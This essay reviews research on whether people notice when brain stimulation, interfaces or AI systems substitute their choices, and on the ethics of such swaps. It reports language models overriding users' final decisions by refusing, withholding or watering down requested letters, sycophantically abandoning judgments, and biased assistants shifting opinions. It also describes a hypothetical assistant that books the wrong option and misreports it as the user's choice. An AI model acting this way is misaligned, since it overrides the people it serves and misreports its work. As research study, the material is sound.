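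Attempts to influence hand choice with weak electric currents through the scalp have had mixed results. *Dual-hemispheric transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over primary motor cortex* (2019) found no effect in 13 adults, either in the group or in any individual. In *Transcranial direct current stimulation of the posterior parietal cortex*, Hirayama, Koga and colleagues (2021) found a bias when they stimulated an area further back in the brain that is active when people choose which hand to reach with. Stimulating the motor cortex may have had no effect because it carries out a choice of hand that other areas have helped to make.

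In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) used magnetic pulses, too weak to cause movement, to prepare the motor cortex to respond faster. People kept more of their sense of agency than with muscle stimulation, but the gain in speed was only about 8 milliseconds. According to Tanaka and colleagues, the method has not been tested on tasks that involve a decision.

There is little firm evidence that a stimulator outside the head can secretly steer a choice of hand. The 1992 claim about awareness is still plausible, though, because people might not notice if their choice were steered. If a pulse did steer the choice to the left hand, the brain would send a command to that hand and predict its movement, and the hand would move as predicted. Nothing would feel wrong, because the influence came before the prediction. The participant was also free to choose either hand, so she would have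 had no earlier decision to compare the movement with.

### A new taste in music

Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, can affect more than movement. In 2014, Mantione, Figee and Denys described a man who received it for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, an area involved in reward. He had previously listened to bands such as the Rolling Stones. Some months after the treatment began, he happened to hear a Johnny Cash song, and from then on he listened to little else. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

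One case can't prove that the current caused the new taste, since people also discover new singers without brain stimulation. But the man's return to his old music when the batteries failed makes it much more likely. He was still right about what he had done, because he did choose the records and enjoy them. The current seems to have altered the liking that guided his choices, and people can't feel where a liking comes from.

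A swap is easier to expose than a change in taste. The man with the wrong photograph could in principle have compared it with the face he remembered. The Johnny Cash fan could have remembered preferring other music and reasonably concluded that his taste had changed.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface can act for someone whose hand doesn't move. In 2010, Lynn and colleagues asked people to move a line on a screen by thought through a fake interface, while a computer program controlled the line. People reported more intentions to move the line when it moved often than when it moved rarely.

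Such an illusion would be harder to produce with a mouse, because people usually know whether they have moved their hand. With the sham interface, the line's behaviour was almost the only evidence of whether their thoughts were having an effect. But the line may have influenced their thoughts as well as their reports. People who see the line seem to respond may try to control it more often. If so, they did have more intentions and were wrong only about what those intentions achieved.

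Users of a real brain-computer interface can compare the movement they attempted with the one they see and feel. Serino and colleagues (2022) studied a person paralysed in all four limbs, whose motor cortex implant decoded attempted movements and whose forearm muscles were stimulated to carry them out. The researchers sometimes made what the person saw or felt contradict the decoded command. The person's sense of agency was stronger when the feedback matched the command, and activity in the motor cortex reflected both the conflict and the feeling of agency. A person can therefore sense a mismatch without an intact path from the brain to the hand. This evidence comes from one user and concerns errors in movement, not in choices.

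Interfaces also make many unintended errors. Tanaka and colleagues describe a system that detects a pattern in brain waves before a voluntary movement and then stimulates the muscle. It preserved more of the sense of agency than earlier methods, but it acted when it shouldn't have, or failed to act when it should have, at rates as high as about 30%.

### When an AI fills in the rest

AI can compensate for poor signals by guessing what the user is trying to do. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, added an "AI copilot" to an interface that reads brain waves through the scalp. With its help, a participant with paralysis hit targets with a cursor at 3.9 times the previous rate. The participant could also move blocks with a robotic arm, which had been impossible without the AI.

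Many interfaces that decode speech for people who can't talk work similarly. They estimate which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model then picks the words that best fit both the signals and each other. This repairs garbled sentences, but it also means that some of the text on the screen comes from the model's estimate of what people usually say.

Better performance doesn't show whose act users take the result to be. The closest evidence comes from the people who spoke of collaborating with the muscle device, but that device didn't guess their goals. An AI that makes choosing feel easy might make users feel more in control even as they contribute less. This is an inference from an experiment without AI in *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency*. Participants felt less in control when the researchers made the images they were responding to harder to see, and not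 just because they thought they had performed worse.

### Does removing the movement remove the warning?

The cursor experiment suggests that people notice a wrong movement far more readily than a wrong result. People rejected 23% of the wrong faces when only the result was wrong, compared with 73% when the cursor had also moved wrongly. If so, an interface that bypasses movement might remove the signal most likely to expose a substitution, which would be a problem for the hope that implants will keep people in charge of AI. But the participants had working hands, used a mouse and made a choice of little importance, so applying the figures to implants is an inference.

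How much of the warning disappears would depend on the interface. Noland Arbaugh, the Neuralink user, thinks of where he wants his cursor to go and watches it travel. If software sent it to the wrong icon, he would see it veer off, much as Vogel's participants did. If the interface jumped straight to the icon it had inferred, he would see no path and would have to check the icon itself.

Completed speech may be harder still to check. Suppose Samira, who can't speak, tries to say "I'm not sure about the operation", and the decoder misses the "not". The sentence on the screen is fluent, fits the conversation and is only one short word off. If she also hears it in a synthetic copy of her old voice, her position is roughly that of the Swedish speakers who heard "green", except that she has felt little or no mouth movement to contradict what she hears.

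Implant users could be more vigilant than this suggests. If the warning in Vogel's experiment came mainly from seeing the cursor in the wrong place, a screen can still provide it. Serino's participant also sensed conflicts that began in a decoded command. And people who use a decoder every day know that it makes mistakes, so under Marchant's model they should suspect the device sooner than their own memory. That advantage might shrink as decoders improve, because errors would become rarer and language models would make the remaining ones more plausible.

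Movement signals can also cause false alarms. Participants rejected the face they wanted in 59% of the trials in which it appeared in the wrong place. Users might likewise reject a result they wanted if an AI reached it in an unexpected way, and a designer who hid the AI's steps to avoid complaints would also hide the evidence of real substitutions.

Researchers could test this by repeating Vogel's design with implant users, altering the cursor's path, the final result, or both. They could then remove the visible path, so that the cursor jumped directly to a face. If seeing the path alerts people to the alteration, they should accept more wrong faces after a jump than after a visible detour, and fewer of them should reject the face they wanted.

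## Do people notice when an AI changes their choices, words or opinions?

Many people already let an AI answer their questions, finish their sentences and draft their letters. The AI can affect their decisions in several ways, and some are easier to notice than others. Suppose Farid is booking a hotel. If he picks one by the harbour and the AI books one by the station, it has swapped his choice, which he could notice by comparing the booking with his request. If the AI's descriptions lead him to prefer the station hotel, it has shifted his opinion. The booking then matches what he wants, so checking it won't reveal the shift. If he takes the harbour hotel from the AI's list and later tells a friend that he found it himself, he has only misremembered where the suggestion came from.

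### Swapped choices between AI answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers often pay people to compare pairs of AI answers, then train a model to produce the kind they prefer. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice if the answer they picked was swapped for the other one. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 exchanges with two AI answers side by side and picked the better answer in each. After each of ten choices, a new page showed only the answer they had supposedly picked, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for their reasons. On four of those ten pages, the page showed the answer they had not picked.

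Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). That is close to the result for the German pupils, who also gave their reasons in writing. In an exchange about why people call Lucifer the morning star, one participant chose an answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a muddled answer that described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

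Wu sorted the explanations by which answer they described, using several language models as raters and checking the results by hand.

| What the explanation after a swap described | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| The answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped-in answer | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

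As with the faces, the clearest cases of confabulation are the explanations that drew on the swapped-in answer, while vague ones such as "Good response. I like it" are weak evidence. Wu suggests that the 69 people who explained the original answer were drawing on an implicit memory of it, but they may instead have noticed the swap without saying so. Someone who sees the wrong answer and blames a glitch might simply explain the choice they really made.

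Twenty participants (40%) showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven objected to at least one, but they caught only 18 of their 44 swaps in total. Another nine never objected but described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. Like the people in Tübingen, they seem to have known that something was wrong and carried on. Wu argues that the reason for their silence doesn't matter to a developer, because the software records only their clicks.

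This was a single online study of 50 people, who had little reason to care which answer won. They may not have had much of a preference either, since they agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The page also showed one answer alone, whereas professional rating software often keeps both in view, which would make a swap easier to spot. The study shows that people can miss a swap when they judge AI text, but the website made the swaps, so it didn't test whether people notice changes an AI makes on their behalf.

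It also does not show that training data are full of swapped choices. In ordinary rating work, the software stores the rater's click, and nobody later shows the rater a different answer as their own choice. But the records can still be wrong. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

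Wu also tested whether developers would notice such errors by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in part of a training set, then training models on it to predict people's preferences. With 10% of the pairs swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to alarm most people. The margin by which a model scored preferred answers above rejected ones was more sensitive. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of the pairs were swapped, and for the larger one, when about 33% were.

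### Telling a language model that it chose the other answer

Developers sometimes replace human raters with language models, so Wu gave fifteen models from eight companies a similar test. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then congratulated the model on preferring the answer it had rejected and asked what made that answer stronger. The model could still read its earlier reply.

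Nine of the fifteen models almost always rejected the false statement, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When DeepSeek-V3 accepted it, the response looked much like human confabulation. The model had called one answer "unhelpful and repetitive", but after the message said it had preferred that answer, it described the same text as "focused, clear, and relevant".

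In another version, the models first gave their choice without reasons. Four then accepted the false statement significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still objected nearly every time, and one did better without its reasons. Wu concludes that some models had been matching the message against the wording of their earlier reasons, while others could judge the two answers again.

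A model that objects to a false record of its choice may still abandon that choice when challenged. In a further test, the message described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Half of the thirteen models with clean data gave way at least 91% of the time. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

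All fifteen models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may behave differently. The comparison with people is also loose, because a model with its earlier reply in view is more like a person holding a written note than one relying on memory. Detection dropped without the reasons, so a user who asks an AI to check whether a booking matches a request may benefit from keeping the full request, with the reasons for it, in the conversation. This is an inference, because Wu tested false statements about a model's own choices, not a user's.

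### A letter that carries out a different decision

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) came closer to testing a substituted decision. Participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a new company. They used an AI assistant to write a letter recommending the company to other investors, then sent it. In the story, a leading investor pulled out 16 days later. Every participant decided to withdraw completely, signed a statement saying so, and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment.

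For 60 people, the assistant wrote the letter announcing the withdrawal. For another 60, it wrote one that only suspended the investment. The full text appeared on the screen, but nothing pointed out the difference. Participants could send the letter, ask for changes or hold it back, and anyone who asked for a letter that announced the withdrawal got one.

| Letter the assistant wrote | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
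|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, as requested | 53 | 0 | 7 |
| Suspension | 7 | 45 | 8 |

Three quarters of the people who received the wrong letter sent it. They were no more likely than the others to say that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their mind. In four other groups, the assistant openly reopened the decision or asked permission to give its view. Fewer people in these groups sent any letter (47% to 61%), but every letter they sent was a cancellation.

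Yang did not ask participants whether they had noticed the change, and asked what they finally wanted only after they had sent the letter. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 then said they wanted to suspend. Some of them may have read the letter, liked the idea and changed their minds. Others may have missed the change and later inferred their intention from the letter. The other 11 said they still wanted to cancel, although they had just sent a letter asking for a suspension. They make up 18% of the group and are the best evidence of a substitution that went unnoticed.

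Participants also weren't firmly committed to their decision. Even when the assistant had written the right letter, 26 of 60 said afterwards that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. The money was imaginary, the assistant's replies were scripted, and most people finished the session in about 15 minutes. Someone with $10,000 of their own at stake would probably read more carefully.

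The scripted behaviour is plausible, though. In a separate test, Yang had six language models discuss a planned public share sale with a simulated company founder, who finally decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote that email in only 9 of 90 runs. In 45 they withheld it or refused, and in 36 they wrote an email that only paused or delayed the sale. In another scenario, about rehiring a dismissed employee, 71 of the 197 letters and announcements they produced contained unrequested changes, mostly apologies or conciliatory phrases. Yang's explanation is that a model can let the picture of the user it formed earlier in the conversation override the user's latest instruction.

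No published experiment appears to have had an AI agent secretly substitute decisions with real consequences for the user, or to have done so over weeks. A survey in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes several ways an agent can fail its user and asks people who have not experienced them how easy they would be to notice. These people may overestimate their ability to notice, given the "choice blindness blindness" found in the 2005 face experiment.

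### Opinions that follow the autocomplete

The strongest evidence on opinions comes from *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell University published in Science Advances in March 2026. According to the abstract, 2,582 people took part in two experiments. They wrote short essays on public questions, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, whether schools should use standardized tests and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. Some wrote alone, while others used an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences and that the researchers had instructed to favour one side.

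In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, one participant typed "In my view", and the AI suggested a completion saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. After writing, participants rated their position from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes". Those who had used the biased AI were, on average, almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who had not.

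An average difference of half a point could mean that half of the people moved by one step, or that one person in eight went from one end of the scale to the other. Either way, it is a difference between groups, and neither the researchers nor the participants could say which individuals would have answered differently without the AI.

Even people who accepted none of the AI's suggestions moved towards its side, so seeing the suggestions was enough to have an effect. But the shift was larger when suggestions appeared during writing than when people read similar material as fixed text. The researchers think the writing assistant works partly by getting people to put its views into their own essays. That fits the hint from the political swaps in Lund that false answers have more effect when people give reasons for them.

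Most participants were unaware of the AI's bias and its influence on them, and roughly three quarters of those with AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The second figure is weaker evidence of blindness than it seems, because people who oppose the death penalty, for example, will find an argument against it reasonable. Some participants already agreed with the AI, and others may have come to agree with it before they answered the question.

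Participants who formed their view while writing would also have had no earlier view to compare it with. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea started with him. His notes would give him a record to check against, although the experiments did not test this habit.

Naaman's team had found much the same before. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an experiment in which most people did not notice that their writing assistant was biased. Naaman said the process felt like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid" rather than persuasion. The team saw the effect again with a different topic. It was still unclear then how long the effect lasts, and the 2026 abstract reports only a survey after the writing task.

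### Do warnings help?

The Cornell team also warned some participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after they used it. Neither warning reduced its influence. A warning given afterwards comes too late to change how people read the suggestions, and they can only guess how far their views have moved. The early warning's failure is more surprising, but people can believe that an assistant is biased in general and still find each suggestion sensible.

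*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a similar result from a slightly different kind of study. People read messages about four policies, including importing medicines and paying college athletes, with a label naming an AI as the author, a label naming a human, or no label. Telling people that an AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive. That may be reasonable, because an argument isn't worse just because an AI wrote it.

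Doubting a model's motives seems to affect persuasion more than knowing that it is a model. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which Americans with common misconceptions about economics, such as mistaken comparisons between government and household budgets, discussed them with a chatbot. Those who thought the chatbot was politically biased were harder to persuade.

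This seems to conflict with the failed warnings about autocomplete. One possible explanation is that a chatbot that disputes your beliefs is visibly arguing with you, so a warning gives you a reason to resist it, while an autocomplete suggestion appears as the end of your own sentence, so you don't see anything to resist. Nobody has compared the two directly. If the explanation is right, a warning would help people only when they can tell which thoughts to suspect.

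### Adopting wrong answers with confidence

People can also knowingly adopt an AI's answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender" when people hardly scrutinise the answer. They gave participants seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

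In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

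| | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| With AI available, when it gave right answers | 71.0% |
| With AI available, when it gave wrong answers | 31.5% |

The 80% overstates the AI's influence, because people often reach the same wrong answer by themselves. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, though it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the chat made no difference to people who left it closed, accuracy must have fallen by about 27 percentage points among those who used it.

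Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some of this extra confidence was justified, because people with the AI solved more puzzles. They solved about 51% on average across right and wrong advice, five points more than people without it. But their confidence rose by twice as much, and it did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers.

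In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. When they consulted the AI, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback, but they still followed more than half. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a wrong answer, while those who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

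A study with a similar finding, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), also found that advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy. This may be worse than an ordinary mistake for someone supervising an AI, because uncertainty often prompts people to check again.

None of this shows choice blindness. Shaw and Nave's participants knew that they had opened the chat and typed its answer themselves. Shaw and Nave suggest that users may come to believe the AI's reasoning was their own, but they measured accuracy and confidence and did not ask participants where they thought their answers had come from.

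Committing to an answer first may make people less likely to follow an AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), Glickman and Sharot asked people whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then showed them a biased AI's answer and let them change theirs. People changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Shaw and Nave's participants followed a wrong answer far more often, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison, since people can see the faces for themselves and may find Shaw and Nave's puzzles baffling. Even though Glickman and Sharot's participants answered first, their later judgements became more biased after working with the biased AI.

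### Forgetting which ideas came from the AI

Someone may know today that an idea came from a chatbot and forget it by next week. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this with 184 people. Each person thought up five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to deal with plastic waste in the ocean, with a chatbot's help on half of the problems. Then they wrote a sentence about each idea, again with or without the chatbot. Some pairs of idea and sentence were therefore entirely their own work, some were made with AI at both steps, and some with AI at only one.

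About a week later, participants saw 40 of their own sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had used the AI to come up with the idea and whether they had used it to write the sentence. They were most accurate when they had done both without the AI.

People had the most trouble when they and the AI had both contributed. When the AI had supplied the idea but the person had written the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than for work done entirely alone. When the person had supplied the idea but the AI had helped with the sentence, the odds were 86% lower. Odds differ from the percentage of correct answers. If people got nine out of ten right for their own work, for example, their odds would be 9 to 1. Odds 95% lower would be 0.45 to 1, or about 31% correct, and odds 86% lower would be 1.26 to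 1, or about 56% correct.

People's odds of correctly identifying the source of the sentences also fell when either step had involved AI, but by less, at 63% to 65%. When the AI had helped with both steps, memory was better than when it had helped with only one, but still worse than for unaided work.

Psychologists explain this by saying that people don't store the source of a memory along with it, but infer it from traces such as how much effort they remember making. If Yusuf takes an idea from a chatbot and spends two minutes turning it into a sentence, he will remember the effort and may take this as a sign that the idea was his too. If the AI did everything, he has no such effort to misinterpret. Zindulka and colleagues also point out that people tend to mistake text that is easy to process for their own, and language models write text that is very easy to read.

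Participants were rightly less confident about work that had involved AI, but they still overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Some courts and journals have asked people to declare their use of AI long after the event, so a writer may sign a false declaration in good faith. People can also make the opposite error and credit the AI with an idea of their own.

The experiment did not compare the chatbot with a human partner, so the results don't show that an AI is worse for source memory than a colleague. Earlier research on brainstorming found that people unknowingly claim each other's ideas too. The test also asked whether an idea had come about with or without the chatbot, which is cruder than asking who thought of it. Someone who discussed a problem with the chatbot, disliked its suggestions and used their own idea could reasonably call that idea theirs and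 still be marked wrong.

### Text that does not feel like one's own

People often do not feel that AI-generated text is theirs, so writing with AI does not always produce illusory authorship. In two studies with 30 and 96 people, Draxler and colleagues (2023) found that users did not consider themselves owners or authors of text an AI had generated for them, yet did not publicly declare the AI as an author. The researchers named this *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. Users were more willing to credit a ghostwriter they believed was human.

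These users knew they had not written the text but put their names to it anyway, so this was not illusory authorship. Together with the results on memory, this suggests that people can be right about who wrote a text on the day and wrong a week later, and that people who publicly claim authorship for convenience might come to believe it. No study here followed the same people from one stage to the next, so this is only a possibility.

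*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that heavy users of a language model were significantly more likely to report that their essays were less creative and not in their own voice. Nearly 70% more of their essays also stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. But people who notice that an essay doesn't sound like them may still miss a change in its meaning. The researchers also had models revise essays from 2021, and the models significantly changed the meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. The original writers never saw the revisions, so the test doesn't show whether they would have objected.

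How much people feel that a text is theirs seems to depend on what they contribute to it. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who had used an AI to help them write replies to posts in online mental health communities. Their sense of ownership depended not only on how much of the text the AI had supplied, but also on whether they had decided what to communicate and had the final say over how to word it. This suggests that people can feel a letter is their own even if they only dictated an outline, as long as it says what they meant.

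Effort may also affect how much people feel that a text is theirs. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) describes a study in which 24 people wrote with six chatbots that were deliberately awkward to use. One made users draft their own reply before it showed them its answer. Another blurred its answer unless they held down four keys at once, which occupied both hands and made copying impractical. All six increased users' sense of ownership, as well as the time and work the task required. Holding down the keys pushed people to write more of the text themselves, so their greater sense of ownership may have been accurate.

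Other results suggest that people's sense of ownership can fail to match what they contributed. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email alone, and a proposal and a cover letter with an AI that suggested one sentence at a time. They felt less ownership of the AI-assisted texts than of the email, by 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. Part of this difference could come from the kind of document, since the unaided task was always an email and a cover letter full of stock phrases may never feel very personal.

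For half of the participants, the AI imitated the style of a short sample of their earlier writing. They recovered about 0.43 points of the lost sense of ownership, even though they took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. One of the few cues writers have that a sentence came from an AI may be that it doesn't sound like them, and an AI that imitates them well would remove that cue.

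## What does it show if a person endorses a substituted decision?

Marta chooses a cottage by a lake over a flat in the old town for her holiday and asks an AI assistant to book it. The assistant books the flat and describes it as her choice. She doesn't notice the switch, enjoys her week there and tells her sister she is glad she picked it.

Someone investigating the assistant might take Marta's approval as evidence that no swap happened, since people usually complain when they get the wrong thing. Marta herself might say it no longer matters who picked the flat, because a decision she stands by is her own.

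### How far approval lowers the suspicion of a swap

In the cursor experiment from *The right face at the wrong place*, people accepted 98.4% of the faces when the computer had changed nothing, 77% after an ordinary swap, and 27% when the computer had dragged the cursor to the face they didn't want.

Suppose an investigator suspects that 10% of a batch of 1,000 such choices were ordinary swaps. People would accept 77 of the 100 swapped faces and about 886 of the 900 real choices. Swaps would therefore make up 77 of the 963 accepted faces, or 8%:

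chance of a swap after approval = (0.10 × 0.77) ÷ (0.10 × 0.77 + 0.90 × 0.984) ≈ 0.08

One person's approval should lower the suspicion of a swap only from 10% to 8%. If the investigator suspects a dragged cursor instead, people would accept only 27 of the 100 swaps, so approval would lower the suspicion to about 3%.

Approval is weak evidence against an ordinary swap because people approve swapped choices almost as readily as real ones. An objection is much stronger evidence of a swap. If 100 of 1,000 choices were ordinary swaps, people would object to 23 of the swaps and only about 14 of the 900 real choices, so an objection should raise the estimated probability of a swap from 10% to about 61%.

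These figures are rough, because each of the 80 participants saw only two examples of each kind of interference. They also apply to faces, whereas people who rated AI answers in Wu's study objected to only 9% of swaps. At that rate, if nobody objected to their real choices, a person's approval would lower the estimated chance of a swap only from 10% to about 9%.

Some participants may also have accepted the swapped face because they really changed their minds, deciding after looking at it for six seconds that they liked it better. The 8% is an estimate of whether a swap happened, not of whether the person now has something they don't want. Marta's approval is poor evidence that the assistant followed her instructions, but quite good evidence that she likes the flat.

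### Does approval make a decision one's own?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people govern themselves when they act on desires that they want to act on. A smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing that her craving did not move her fails to govern herself. On a strict version of this view, she does govern herself if she has no objection to the craving, even if she couldn't have resisted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), theories of this kind treat the origin of a person's higher-order attitudes, such as her wishes about her own desires, as irrelevant.

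On Frankfurt's view, Marta's stay in the flat is her own because she wants to be there and is content to want it. But his theory concerns people's relation to their own motives, and none of Marta's motives led to the booking. Her approval can therefore make the stay hers without making the booking her decision.

A well-known objection to Frankfurt is that the wish to have a desire is only another desire. If a desire is mine because I endorse it, something must make the endorsement mine too, and a further endorsement would raise the same question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt replied by appealing first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no "restlessness or resistance" towards them.

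Satisfaction may stop the regress, since people can be satisfied without making another judgement. But it is a poor safeguard against a hidden swap. Marta feels no resistance because she doesn't know what happened, and a more skilful deception would leave her even more satisfied.

Gerald Dworkin, whose theory resembles Frankfurt's, did not think that endorsement was enough. In *Personal Autonomy*, Vice (1999) sets out Dworkin's two conditions. People must identify with their desires and values after critical reflection, and others must not have influenced that reflection in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual". Dworkin called the second condition procedural independence. Marta probably fails it if she endorses the booking as her own decision, because her reflection starts from the assistant's false account of what she decided.

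### Does it matter how the approval came about?

John Christman and Alfred Mele go further and make a person's history part of the test for self-government. Suppose two women hold exactly the same values. One developed them over years of experience and argument, while the other was brainwashed into them last night. Both endorse their values now, so a theory based only on present endorsement must treat them alike. Christman and Mele can say that the second woman does not govern herself, because she acquired her values through brainwashing.

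The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives a reason to take seriously how a person came to have her desires. If someone has manipulated her, her judgements about her desires may be just as distorted as the desires themselves, so asking her to reflect harder would not solve the problem.

Marta likes the flat because she has spent a week there and found it bright and quiet, which is an ordinary way to come to like a place. But her belief that she chose it comes from what the assistant told her. A historical theory can therefore accept her liking for the flat as her own and still deny that she decided to book it.

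However, adding history may not avoid the regress. The theory needs a standard for which histories are acceptable. If an acceptable history is one the person would approve of on reflection, someone can ask whether that reflection is her own. If philosophers set the standard instead, she might count as failing to govern herself because of a rule she has good reasons to reject.

Another objection is that everyone is influenced by things they did not choose. Marta's fondness for lakes may come from childhood holidays her parents picked. Some philosophers think a decision is not self-governed if causes outside the person's control fully determine it, but on that view her original choice of the cottage might be no more her own than the swap. *Personal Autonomy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a theory is incomplete if it lists some influences as bad without explaining why.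 One explanation is that bad influences leave people less able to respond to reasons.

The objection is strong against a general theory of how people should acquire their values, but weaker against the claim that a swap wrongs Marta. Her parents gave her a taste for lakes without misreporting her own decision to her. The swap hid a reason she would have acted on. If she had known that the assistant had ignored her instructions, she could have asked it to book the cottage.

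Telling her the truth would show whether she still approves once she knows about the swap. If she said "I'm glad it happened anyway", she could knowingly accept the flat from then on. Even that would not prove she would have agreed beforehand, because the swap may have changed her taste, as swaps seem to have done for some people in the face experiment by Johansson et al. (2013).

### Swaps between options that are nearly equal

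Defenders of the assistant could say that the person had no firm preference for it to override. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people often form their preferences while choosing. People favour a medical treatment more when they are told the chance of survival than when they are told the equivalent chance of death. What they seem to prefer can also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Choosing changes people's preferences mainly when those preferences were weak to begin with.

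Suppose Marta could hardly decide between the cottage and the flat, and picked the cottage because she had just seen a nice photograph of it. On another day she might have picked the flat. The swap would then have overridden a passing inclination rather than a settled preference.

This defence works for some swaps, but it doesn't show that the assistant was entitled to make them. A couple may like the names Clara and Elise equally well and settle on Clara. If the registrar writes down Elise, he has still overridden their decision. People also miss swaps between options they see as very different. In the Swedish survey of moral opinions, participants missed almost a third of the reversals of their most extreme ratings.

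Many small swaps can also add up to a large change. In a further test of training data by Wu, reversing the recorded preference for the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls made the smaller model change its own preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the clearest 30% were reversed.

This test concerned training data rather than people's lives, but small changes add up in other settings too. An assistant that always favoured one hotel chain when its user was nearly undecided might never disappoint her, yet over several years and across millions of users it could redirect a great deal of money.

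### Is a person who misses a swap ignorant of their own mind?

Philosophers disagree about what a choice-blind person gets wrong. On the usual interpretation, Marta chose the cottage, thinks she chose the flat, and credits herself with a preference she doesn't have. On another interpretation, her choice has changed, because believing that she picked the flat led her to prefer it. She reports her current preference correctly and is unaware only that it changed and why.

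Two main arguments support the second interpretation. First, people who sincerely say that they prefer something, and can give reasons, usually deserve to be believed, and an inconsistent choice a few minutes earlier doesn't prove them wrong. Second, their later behaviour sometimes matches their new preference, as it did with faces and political opinions. The interpretation suits political opinions particularly well, since people often understand the arguments on both sides.

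The later behaviour is weaker support than it seems, because researchers usually measured it after people had explained the swapped choice. In Lund, people who stated a false political answer without explaining it also moved towards it, but by less than those who gave reasons, so part of the new preference may have formed only as people explained it. Neither interpretation fits every experiment. In the Singapore experiment, swaps only weakened the original preference for a face, and the effect did not last.

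Under the second interpretation, the person still makes one error. When someone holding the wrong photograph says "I chose her because she smiled", her claim about the past is false even if she now prefers that face. Her memory of the choice is wrong, but her endorsement may be right. Missing a swap shows that people can be unaware of what they decided and why they changed their minds, but not that they don't know what they like.

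The two interpretations suggest different remedies. If people misremember their choices, they need help keeping track of them, but if their preferences change too easily, they need help resisting false statements about what they chose. A written record could help with both, though someone could still read it and change her mind.

### Whose goals govern the person and the AI together?

In a coupled human-AI system, a person's approval does not show whose goals direct the system. Kanwal and Tran point out that if an AI aims only to satisfy the preferences people express, nobody can tell from its success whether it respects their agency or shapes what they want.

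Kanwal and Tran propose several limits on how an AI may change a person, one of which is reflective endorsement. It requires the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by her final preferences, to stay below a set level. Suppose that Marta would have rated the cottage 70 and the flat 60 before her holiday, and afterwards rates them 65 and 75. The assistant gave her the flat, which was worse by 10 points on her earlier preferences but better on her final ones, so it passes the test. They therefore also want limits on manipulation and on how far an AI may distort people's beliefs.

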